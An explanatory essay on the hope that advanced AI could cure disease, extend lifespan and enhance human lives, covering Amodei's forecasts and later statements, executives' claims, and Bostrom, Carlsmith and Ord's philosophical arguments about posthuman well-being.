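# Using advanced AI to lengthen and improve human life: how good it could be, and how much priority it deserves

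## What is hoped for from advanced AI, and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human thought. Many of those who build it or write about it expect later, stronger versions to find cures, slow ageing, relieve depression, and perhaps make people healthier, cleverer and happier than anyone has yet been. These expectations combine two hopes, either of which could come true without the other. One is to remove misery, meaning disease, mental illness and early death. The other is to extend human capacities beyond what people have so far shown.

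Alzheimer's disease shows why the first hope meets so little resistance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks readers to imagine doctors regrowing the neurons that a patient has lost. The patient, her family and her doctors agree on what went wrong, and they would know the treatment had worked if she recognised her daughter again. Now suppose that a healthy woman of forty uses the same technique to make her memory several times better than any human's has been. She has lost nothing, so she has no earlier state to measure the result against. She may find that she recalls every insult as sharply as every kindness. Someone can consistently want the cure without reservation and still doubt the upgrade.

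Scholars disagree at much the same point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025), almost no one who writes on the subject rejects new medical tools for healing, but writers disagree about uses that go beyond it. This is partly because biomedical techniques improve particular traits and leave the rest of the person unchanged, which makes trade-offs hard to avoid. For example, a longer life might bring a longer period of frailty.

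### Treatment and enhancement

A treatment restores or protects health, while an enhancement raises a capacity above the normal human range. Bioethicists often use "enhancement" more broadly, for any biomedical improvement beyond what health requires. In that sense, giving growth hormone to a short but healthy child is an enhancement even if the child ends up at an ordinary height. Hopes for advanced AI mostly concern enhancement in the first, narrower sense.

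The same tool can be a treatment or an enhancement, depending on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the developer of even a very exotic enhancement can therefore nearly always cite some medical use to justify the research. So a society that pays to develop treatments will also acquire many of the tools for enhancement, whether or not it wants them.

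The line is less firm than these examples suggest. On one account, health means being able to do what other people of the same age and sex can do, and treatment brings a patient back to that level. Vaccines are hard to classify on this account because they can raise resistance to infection above normal, yet nobody wants to exclude them from medicine. On a rival account, an intervention is treatment if it targets a disease. Growth hormone then counts if the child has a diagnosable deficiency, and a vaccine counts because it targets a recognised illness.

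Ageing fits neither account well. A ninety-year-old's weakness is normal for her age, so on the first account, restoring her to the strength of a thirty-year-old is enhancement. On the second, it depends on whether doctors class ageing as a disease. Yet she would gain nothing that young people lack. Life extension therefore belongs partly to each hope. Sparing people decline and early death resembles medicine, while living to two hundred would go beyond what any human being has done.

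### Measuring longer and better lives

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if current death rates at each age stayed the same throughout their life (Health Data Collaborative, *Life expectancy at birth*, 2015). It summarises present conditions and does not forecast the effects of future medicine. The world figure is roughly 73 years.

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise a long way while the maximum lifespan, the greatest age that anyone reaches, stays the same. If half of a population dies at 40 and half at 80, life expectancy is 60. If doctors then cure whatever kills people at 40, and those people live to 80 instead, life expectancy rises to 80, but the maximum lifespan is still 80. Researchers would have to slow or reverse ageing to raise the maximum.

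Healthy lifespan is the number of years a person lives in good health. The World Health Organization tracks a population version, healthy life expectancy, which its *Healthy Life Expectancy Metadata* defines as the average number of years that a person can expect to live in "full health", after allowing for illness and injury. If everyone in a population lives 70 years in full health and then ten years at half of full health, healthy life expectancy is 70 plus 5, or 75.

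Writers on longevity use "escape velocity" for the point at which medicine adds more than one year to a person's remaining life expectancy each calendar year. Someone with thirty years of remaining life expectancy ordinarily has a little over twenty-nine a year later, but at escape velocity she would have more than thirty. This would not make anyone immortal, because accidents and violence would still kill people.

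Health economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by how good it is. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The usual scale runs from 0, for being dead, to 1, for full health, with negative weights for states worse than death. This scale suits the first hope well but suits the second, enhancement, badly, because it has no value for a life better than full health. Writers who want to count enhancement must either allow weights above 1 or compare future lives with present ones directly, and both methods require a number that no patient survey can provide.

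### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with first stating the idea clearly, in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

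Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, instead uses the term "powerful AI". He means AI that is better than Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of fast copies, which can work unaided for days or weeks. He pictures an enormous staff of excellent scientists, which does not require any single mind beyond human comprehension.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. Alignment is distinct from ability, so a system could be superb at designing drugs and still be misaligned. Alignment in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome, since the developers or users may intend harm.

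An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world tyranny that could never be overthrown would qualify, even if everyone survived its founding. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered.

How much worse extinction is than other disasters depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only to the extent that they are better or worse for particular people, which in this debate usually means people alive today. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may exist in the future also counts.

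Suppose that a hundred people live on an island, and that a drug would give each of them thirty more good years but leave them all sterile. They would be equally content with or without children. If they refuse the drug, a thousand more people will eventually live there, for seventy good years each. On a person-affecting view, the islanders should take the drug, because they gain 3,000 years and the thousand people who never exist are not there to be harmed. On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, they should refuse it, because 70,000 years of good life outweigh 3,000. The two views agree about what the drug does but differ over whose welfare counts. This difference also explains why, as Bostrom observes, the deaths of individuals stand out on the first view and existential risk becomes central on the second.

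### From Huxley to the AI companies

People have wished for longer and fuller lives since ancient times, and by the eighteenth century this wish had taken a scientific form. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher, speculated that the human lifespan might lengthen with no fixed limit, until people died only from accidents or a very gradual wearing out.

The name "transhumanism" came much later. A French engineer used it in 1937 and a Canadian writer in 1940, but the British biologist Julian Huxley popularised it in a 1957 essay. Scholars often date his coinage of the word to 1927 or 1957. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Ingrid Dunér, 2025) traces it to a private note of 11 February 1951, in which Huxley took up the word "transhuman" from a play by T. S. Eliot and proposed a "religion of the future". He used "transhumanism" in lectures that April.

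Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* already contains both hopes. It describes most human lives so far as afflicted by poverty, disease or oppression, and holds that science has shown people that they need not be chronically ill or underfed. It also says that the species can deliberately "transcend itself" as a whole. His proposed methods were education, techniques of spiritual development, better towns and a population policy, and he did not mention computers.

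Huxley was also a committed eugenicist who expected eugenics to become part of the religion of the future. In the United States alone, authorities forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Advocates of enhancement today generally stress individual choice, but because of this history, critics reasonably expect them to explain how their proposals differ from earlier eugenics.

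Transhumanism became an organised movement around 1990. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in California in 1988 and the Extropy Institute four years later. People who had been pursuing life extension, space settlement or AI separately came together on the institute's email list. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable. Pearce wanted to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, at first with drugs and perhaps later with genetic engineering, and then to redesign minds for levels of well-being that nobody has experienced. Bostrom used "posthuman" to mean a being whose healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity goes well beyond the present human maximum.

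The same circle also did much to define the danger. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002 and ranked superintelligence high among its sources. Some of the same people have written about both the hope and the danger ever since, which is one reason today's debate does not divide neatly into enthusiasts and worriers.

In October 2024, Amodei forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could cure most physical and mental illness within a decade or so of its arrival. He also wrote about raising the "baseline" of human health and experience. He kept some distance from the older movement, setting aside "sci-fi" visions of a singularity and placing mind uploading, the copying of a brain into software, outside his forecast period. Most of his hopes would have been familiar to readers of *Extropy*, but he runs a company that is trying to build the technology and has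 a commercial interest in its promise.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

AI now does a substantial share of the work of improving AI, though people still direct it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They complete 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate also ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. The non-profit evaluator METR spent almost three months examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company's models are improving about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March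 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself, used mainly to assist researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work inside the companies than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is widening. Agents that fail at more than half of half-day research tasks are not superintelligent, but a success rate that doubles in seven months makes it hard to dismiss superintelligence as far-fetched.

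### Where the views divide

Whether any of this is possible depends partly on AI and partly on the human body, since a drug against ageing must still work in people, who age slowly. Whether it would be good is a separate question. Someone may accept that medicine could stop ageing but deny that a life of three hundred years would be better than one of eighty. The value of capacities beyond the human range is also hard to judge. Everyone has some idea of what a cure is worth, because everyone has experienced health and illness, but nobody has lived with such capacities, and it is unclear how much weight to give the attraction or distaste people feel when they imagine doing so.

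How much to risk for these gains depends on all of those answers and on the islanders' dispute. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe is as bad as the loss of the rest of their lives, and the old and the sick have a strong claim to faster progress. If possible future people count too, a catastrophe is far worse, and waiting many years may be justified even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly.

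## The view that AI could cure most disease and lengthen life within a decade

Dario Amodei, who did research in biology and neuroscience before he worked on AI, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would give medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That period begins only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He is also describing what would follow "if everything goes right".

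Each copy in this vast workforce would read, write and act ten to a hundred times as fast as a human. The copies would have no bodies, but they could order materials, control laboratory robots and tell human staff which experiment to run next. He calls this workforce a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### What more intelligence can speed up

Amodei takes a position between those who imagine that such a workforce would solve every scientific problem within days and those who think it would add little because science is already limited more by data and institutions than by ideas. He borrows the concept of marginal return from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring pilots. The marginal return to intelligence is how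 much a task speeds up when the people or machines doing it become more intelligent, and it is high only where intelligence is in short supply.

Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress on a task no matter how intelligent the workers are. One is the speed of the physical world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last one's result. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, and even brilliant newcomers would have to wait for a bigger accelerator.

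Intrinsic complexity is a different obstacle, because even good data may not help much. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only three days. Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. Finally, physical laws set limits that nobody can change. For example, a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

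He expects all of these limits except physical law to loosen with time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or improve the science enough that human trials can be smaller. In such cases, AI would achieve little at first and more as it found ways around the obstacles. He thinks AI will probably improve AI, but that this will matter less than I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" suggests, because an even smarter system would face the same slow experiments.

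### From a few discoveries to a century of progress

Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist that chooses questions, invents ways of measuring things and runs a laboratory much as a professor does, by telling others what to try. He thinks many biologists have the wrong picture of AI when they expect it to help them analyse data without giving them better data. They expect this because biology seems to offer low returns to intelligence. Experiments are slow, data are noisy, and the body's chemistry is so tangled that researchers struggle to change one part of it predictably.

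He starts from the history of the field, estimating that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools or techniques. CRISPR lets researchers edit genes in living organisms, genome sequencing lets them read DNA cheaply, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. Such tools matter so much because they let researchers measure or change things they previously couldn't, which eases the shortages that slow biology down.

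He then argues that these discoveries are rare because talent is rare. The same few people often make several of them, which points to skill more than luck or patient searching. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The inventors of mRNA vaccines lost years because colleagues would not support the work. Successful projects have often been small and unfashionable, so a lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Because most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

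Amodei infers from this that many more gifted researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, and that powerful AI would supply them. Ten times the usual rate gives 50 years of progress in five years and 100 in ten. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

Fitting 100 years of progress into ten also requires the rest of biology and medicine to speed up as much as the major discoveries do. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and only that half became ten times as fast, progress overall would be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth. Amodei reaches 100 because he believes that nearly everything else in the field follows from the major discoveries, and because his virtual biologists would do the routine work as well.

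Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which he admits may sound absurd, but he is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one. This is because more projects can run in parallel, but the delays within each project remain. If a treatment needs six rounds of mouse studies, each lasting four months and designed using the results of the last, the studies take two years, however clever the designers are. A larger workforce could run a thousand such projects at once, but none of them would finish any earlier.

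### Why clinical trials might go faster

Testing drugs on people is the most obvious delay of this kind. According to an OpenAI paper, the full path from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but he thinks much of it arises because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to find out whether it does more good than harm.

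Standard statistics confirm that weak drugs need large trials. Suppose half of patients with a disease survive for a year without treatment. If a drug raises the proportion to 55%, a trial needs roughly 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the drug raises it to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough, though such a small trial would miss rare side effects.

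Amodei's example of a product that plainly worked is the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. If a very effective drug takes around a year from start to finish, researchers can make several attempts within a decade and work on many diseases at once. Better cell and animal models might also reduce the number of attempts needed. Distribution takes time after approval too. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told an interviewer that it took about a year and a half after the first COVID-19 vaccines to distribute them widely. But he thinks medicine is unusual among technologies because people generally do use a treatment once it exists.

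### What he expects medicine to achieve

Amodei turns "a century of progress" into specific forecasts by estimating what human scientists would probably achieve by 2100 without AI, then assuming that AI would bring those achievements much sooner. He says the method is not rigorous and the details will almost certainly be wrong.

He expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. Medicine made much of this progress in the twentieth century, and mRNA technology may in principle allow a vaccine against anything. The most likely exceptions are fast-evolving bacteria such as the drug-resistant strains found in hospitals. He thinks embryo screening and a safer successor to CRISPR could deal with most genetic disease. He considers heart disease and diabetes easier than cancer, partly because deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half.

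For cancer, Amodei again relies on a trend. Death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades, which he takes to mean that people are on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. A steady fall of 2% a year would cut the death rate by 64% over 50 years and by 87% over 100. Amodei is hoping for somewhat more. He thinks both deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers might persist. He expects the additional reduction to come from drugs that destroy tumours at their very beginning and from treatments fitted to the genome of each cancer, which currently take too much expert time to be common.

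Amodei is optimistic about Alzheimer's disease because scientists understand it so badly. He thinks better measuring tools can solve this kind of problem, and that a fairly simple intervention may prevent the disease once someone has found its cause. He is much less sure about repairing brains that the disease has already damaged, so the woman in Bostrom's example, whose doctors regrow her lost neurons, is among the patients to whom he promises least.

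### Mental illness and ordinary moods

Amodei applies the same reasoning to mental illness. He guesses that scientists without AI would cure or prevent most of it within 100 years, so AI might do it in five to ten. He thinks conditions such as depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder probably arise from some mixture of faults in brain chemistry and in how networks of neurons behave. Researchers can already record and alter the activity of neurons in living animals, and he expects better tools for doing this to show what has gone wrong. Neuroscience, unlike the rest of medicine, can also learn from experiments on artificial neural networks, which are far easier than experiments on brains. He mentions a mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and that others later found in mice.

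Psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities may be harder to treat, because they seem to reflect how the brain developed from the start. A cure might require returning an adult brain to an earlier, more changeable state. Amodei is very uncertain whether this is possible, though his instinct is to be hopeful.

He also expects solutions to everyday problems such as anxiety, short temper, drowsiness and poor concentration. Chemists have already found drugs that affect alertness and focus, including caffeine and modafinil, and he thinks they have probably missed many others. He then discusses enhancing ordinary experience. Most people have moments of creative inspiration, compassion or deep peace, but some have them far more often, and drugs can occasionally bring them on. He concludes that such moments could make up a larger part of people's lives.

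### A lifespan of 150

The boldest item on the list is a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he argued at Davos in January 2025 that if biologists would need 100 years to double the lifespan, and AI can fit 100 years of biology into five to ten, the doubling could come in five to ten years.

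The earlier doubling came mostly from saving children. An average of 150 would exceed the greatest age on record, 122, so reaching it would depend on slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend, because he thinks a smooth trend in anything complicated is usually the sum of very different advances. He adds that people are clearly not at a theoretical limit, since some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years.

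Ageing is also the hardest case for his argument about trials, since a drug might take decades to show its effect. He thinks researchers most need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows within a short time whether a person's ageing has slowed. A drug must not be able to improve the biomarker without also slowing ageing. Even with such a biomarker, nobody could confirm the forecast within his ten years, because a person who was 40 when the drugs arrived would not turn 150 for another 110 years. He suggests that once lifespans reached 150, most people now alive might reach escape velocity, though he says that biology may not allow it.

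Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He cites the eradication of smallpox as evidence that well-run campaigns can succeed there, and he suggests aiming for developing countries to be healthier by then than rich ones are today.

### What other AI executives forecast

Other AI chief executives make claims similar to Amodei's. Promises to cure cancer, or even all disease, are now nearly universal among them, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. It quotes a September 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "maybe with 10GW of compute" AI could work out how to cure cancer. Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman gave no argument comparable to Amodei's, and OpenAI needs investors to pay for computing on that scale.

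Demis Hassabis has made the strongest claim. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In April 2025 he told an interviewer that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, as reported in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. He also said that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. His own post about the interview, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, was more cautious, saying that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease".

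In February 2026 Hassabis spoke of a new golden age of discovery in 10 to 15 years, and said simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. At the time, Isomorphic hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year, according to Ta Nea's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported good results from laboratory and animal work, and said its first drugs were still on their way to trials in people.

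Anthropic also has a stake in medicine. Core Memory reported that it bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old company with fewer than ten employees, for $400 million in stock, and that OpenAI formed a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk soon afterwards. The executives who make these forecasts know the technology unusually well, but they also raise money from people who believe the forecasts.

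### "More a cliche than it is inspiring"

In July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing the promised ten years of scientific progress each year. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' limited ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

Amodei went further on 15 August, in a post on X that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Critics had accused him of turning the public against AI by dwelling on its dangers. He answered that the public had turned against AI because of a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and that advertising would not fix this. "Saying that AI will cure cancer is more a cliche than it is inspiring," he wrote, adding that most people think it deceptive. He said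 that "actually curing cancer" would work. The most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, he wrote, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

The post did not withdraw the forecast. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, Amodei wrote that his father had died of hepatitis C only a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95% of patients. He also hoped for "early glimmers" of results within months. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports that an OpenAI employee doubted that results would be enough, since drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses.

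Three months later he repeated the promise with fewer qualifications. In a video for investors on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. In 2024 he had expected some cancers to remain and had doubted that doctors could reverse existing Alzheimer's. To meet the new date, powerful AI must exist already if medicine then needs the full ten years he allowed in his essay, or arrive by late 2031 if it needs only five. Anthropic made the video to help sell 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total, according to figures in Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past’*.

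Some of the doubters are themselves investing in the technology. The drug company Eli Lilly is building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory with the chip maker Nvidia, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, thought it would be amazing if Amodei's prediction came true but that this was "not likely", because so much of biology remains unmapped and randomised trials in people take so long, as Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*.

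## The view that human lives could become far better than any lived so far

If every forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* came true, and politics improved as much as medicine, cancer and depression would be gone. The injustices that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wants people to end would be gone too, from persecution to the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry (*The Long Reflection*, 2020, an extract from his book *The Precipice*). Everyone would live about as well as the healthiest and luckiest people do today, and would score 1 on the QALY scale.

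Bostrom, Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith all think that people in such a world would still be missing most of what life could offer. Carlsmith compares the gap between the repaired world and the best possible future to the difference between sleeping and waking. Patient surveys can't help settle this claim because it is about values above 1, so its defenders have to argue for it in other ways.

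### Bostrom's argument from the space of possible lives

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside whether enhancement is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

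He describes how the change might go for one person. At first her bad knee heals and hard books begin to make sense. She plays the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. She is still within the normal human range. Much later, on her 170th birthday, she feels stronger than ever, and she has invented forms of art that use abilities no human has had.

The argument behind this story also draws on an earlier paper by Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*. It has four premises:

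1. Human biology gives people access to only a small part of the possible ways of living, thinking and feeling.
2. Some of the rest is probably very valuable.
3. Enhancement could open some of those valuable ways of living to people.
4. People can have reason to want them even if they cannot appreciate them now.

If all four are true, people have a reason to explore beyond the human range, though other reasons might outweigh it.

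Human biology clearly limits what people can understand and experience. Chimpanzees cannot follow human philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that humans are the only animal without such limits. Nobody can picture a 200-dimensional shape, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember them all. Some animals navigate by magnetism or sonar. Humans may lack other sensibilities without knowing it, just as people who had no ear for music would not know what they lacked.

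Bostrom uses an analogy to argue that some ways of living no one has tried are probably valuable. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests, rivers and a sea. The tribe has not explored any of it, but it would be odd to assume that everything worth having lies in the valley.

The large number of possible lives supports this view less than the story suggests, because a larger space of possible lives also contains more terrible ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a million posthuman ways of living is better than any human life and one in a hundred is worse than any. The wonderful ones exist, as Bostrom says, but someone who picked at random would be ten thousand times as likely to get a terrible one. Although nobody proposes picking at random, the argument still favours a careful search over a fast one,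 and Bostrom himself recommends exploring in small steps. Ord would wait longer. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe. It could then spend perhaps centuries on what he calls the Long Reflection, a public conversation about questions such as whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common.

### Evidence from people near the top of the human range

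Bostrom's better argument for the value of enhancement starts from people who already have unusual abilities. A hundred dollars matters far more to a pauper than to a millionaire, but a gain in ability does not seem to matter less to people who already have a lot of it. In Bostrom's experience, gifted people are if anything keener than others to improve. He guesses that a gifted musician would keep practising even in solitary confinement for life, where nobody could pay or admire her. If gains in ability are still rewarding at the top of the human range, it would be a strange coincidence for them to stop being rewarding just above it.

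But the gains could continue and still add up to very little. Suppose that doubling a person's musical ability makes her life better by 10 units, and that each further doubling adds half as much as the one before. Every doubling would improve her life, but together they would never add more than 20 units. Whether enhanced lives would be *far* better therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which Bostrom concedes is hard to find out. He also admits that the musicians may be biased. Perhaps they became so good because they cared unusually about music from the start, in which case their eagerness reflects their temperament rather than the value of greater ability.

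Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress. These answers are inconsistent, since adding restrictions shouldn't make a longer life more attractive. Bostrom suspects that people give the answer they think is expected of them until the question begins to resemble a real choice.

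He gives more weight to the views of the very old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on their behalf had expected them to give up considerably more. This is good evidence that the young underrate life at 90, but weaker evidence about life at 170, because no patient was older than 98.

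Bostrom compares the old with people who become paraplegic, most of whom find their lives worth living, although many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic. Part of the explanation is that people adapt. This also poses a problem for his view, because if people adapt to gains as well as losses, someone with a superb memory and a perfect body might end up about as contented as she was before. This is one reason his list needs to include emotional capacity separately from health and cognition.

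### Wanting a life that one cannot yet appreciate

Even if technology could make wonderful posthuman lives available, it is not obvious why anyone should want a life she can't imagine. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom answers with a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, you value something exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and had thought about it as clearly as you could.

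Philosophers call a theory of this kind dispositional because it defines value by how a person would respond under certain conditions. Fragility is also a disposition, since a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The phrase "want to want" excludes mere cravings. A smoker trying to quit wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't, so the cigarette is not a value for him in Lewis's sense.

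The theory lets Bostrom say that posthuman goods may already be among people's values. He compares humans to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love. A ten-year-old girl who finds it disgusting might still want to want it if she knew what it was like. So someone who pursues posthuman goods need not be abandoning her present values for alien ones, and may instead be finding out what her present values include.

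The phrase "perfectly acquainted" raises a difficulty. Suppose a pill makes anyone who takes it love the hum of refrigerators and feel glad that they love it. Someone who has taken it knows this pleasure firsthand and endorses it while thinking clearly. Yet it is hard to believe that the hum was already a value for her before she took the pill. But if her judgment does not count because the pill changed her, the judgments of posthumans may not count either, since nobody could get to know their pleasures without new faculties.

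One possible reply is that some changes give a person access to a thing, while others install a liking for it. A deaf woman who gains her hearing and comes to love Bach has gained access to music, and her love of it is her own response. Better senses, memory and understanding seem to give access in the same way. Changes to emotion are harder to defend on these grounds because they alter the faculty with which a person judges. The comparison with romantic love has a similar weakness, since children are born with bodies that will later make them capable of such love, but adults have no comparable natural potential for posthuman emotions.

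Bostrom does not rely entirely on Lewis. By 2008 he was stressing that nobody alive is perfectly rational or perfectly informed, so even a unanimous wish to become posthuman would not prove that doing so was a good idea. He calls his argument defeasible, meaning further information could overturn it. He also says his conclusion fits many theories of value. For a hedonist, who believes pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a more pleasant life is better whether or not anyone currently wants it.

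### What the best moments show

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter from a possible future self of the reader. The future self asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in prayer or in conversation with friends. Within an hour, the "soot of ordinary life" had covered it. She then asks for three changes: to secure life against ageing and disease, to expand the mind, and to raise well-being. Beyond relieving misery, she says, there is an "upside imperative" to enable enjoyments that nobody has yet had.

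Carlsmith argues that life can be at least as good as these remembered experiences, because people have actually had them. He adds that it can probably be much better, because nothing suggests that the human brain has reached the limit of what is possible. He thinks people underrate even the first point, because the experiences are hard to remember accurately once they have faded.

The first step is sound for moments, but moments of bliss can make up very little of a life. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day will have about 350,000 waking hours in 60 years of adulthood. One hour of bliss a month would fill 0.2% of that time, and an hour a day would still fill only about 6%. Lives could therefore improve enormously without any experience better than the best that people have already had, and Amodei's hope for more frequent moments of inspiration or peace requires nothing more. But bliss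 may depend partly on being rare. The letter acknowledges that people are relieved when things return to normal, because they are not suited to lasting bliss.

Carlsmith supports the second step by pointing out that the human brain falls far short of what physics allows. It has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at hundreds of metres per second at most. Small changes in chemistry can transform a person's mood. Differences in the number and arrangement of brain cells that are small compared with what is possible separate ants from mice, and monkeys from people. He expects that patient, careful exploration of other designs would lead to experiences far better than any so far.

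Ord reasons similarly. He told Fitch that peak experiences "point to what everyday existence could be", and that there are "almost no known limits" from physics, biology or psychology on how good the future could be. Ord is right to say "known", because scientists have no theory of what makes an experience good that they could use to work out where any limit would lie.

The facts about neurons and watts show that people could build minds larger and faster than human ones, but not that such minds would have better experiences. A sperm whale's brain is several times as heavy as a person's, but that alone is no reason to think its joys are several times as deep. The comparison between species has the same weakness. Humans plainly think better than dogs do, but it is much less clear that a human's happiest hour is better than a dog's. Chemistry is stronger evidence, because it affects how good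 experience feels and not just how much a brain can do. Even so, all the examples fall within the range that people and other animals already experience.

Carlsmith himself thinks that if his view is wrong, the reason will probably be human values rather than physics. There may be minds with experiences far deeper and more intense than any human's, but people might be unable to care about such experiences much more than they care about the good things they already know. He thinks it more likely that people who came to understand the best future would recognise it as a fuller form of what they had loved in their own best moments. He also distinguishes concrete pictures of such a future from "sublime" ones, which stress how far it is beyond present understanding.

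Ordinary life offers some support for his guess, since people keep discovering that they value things they once could not have imagined valuing. But each of those discoveries was within the reach of a human brain. The peak-experience argument establishes that most people's lives could be much better than they are, up to the level of the best hours humans have had. Extending the argument to lives far better than any human has lived is a reasonable conjecture, but it would fail if human values are as limited as Carlsmith fears.

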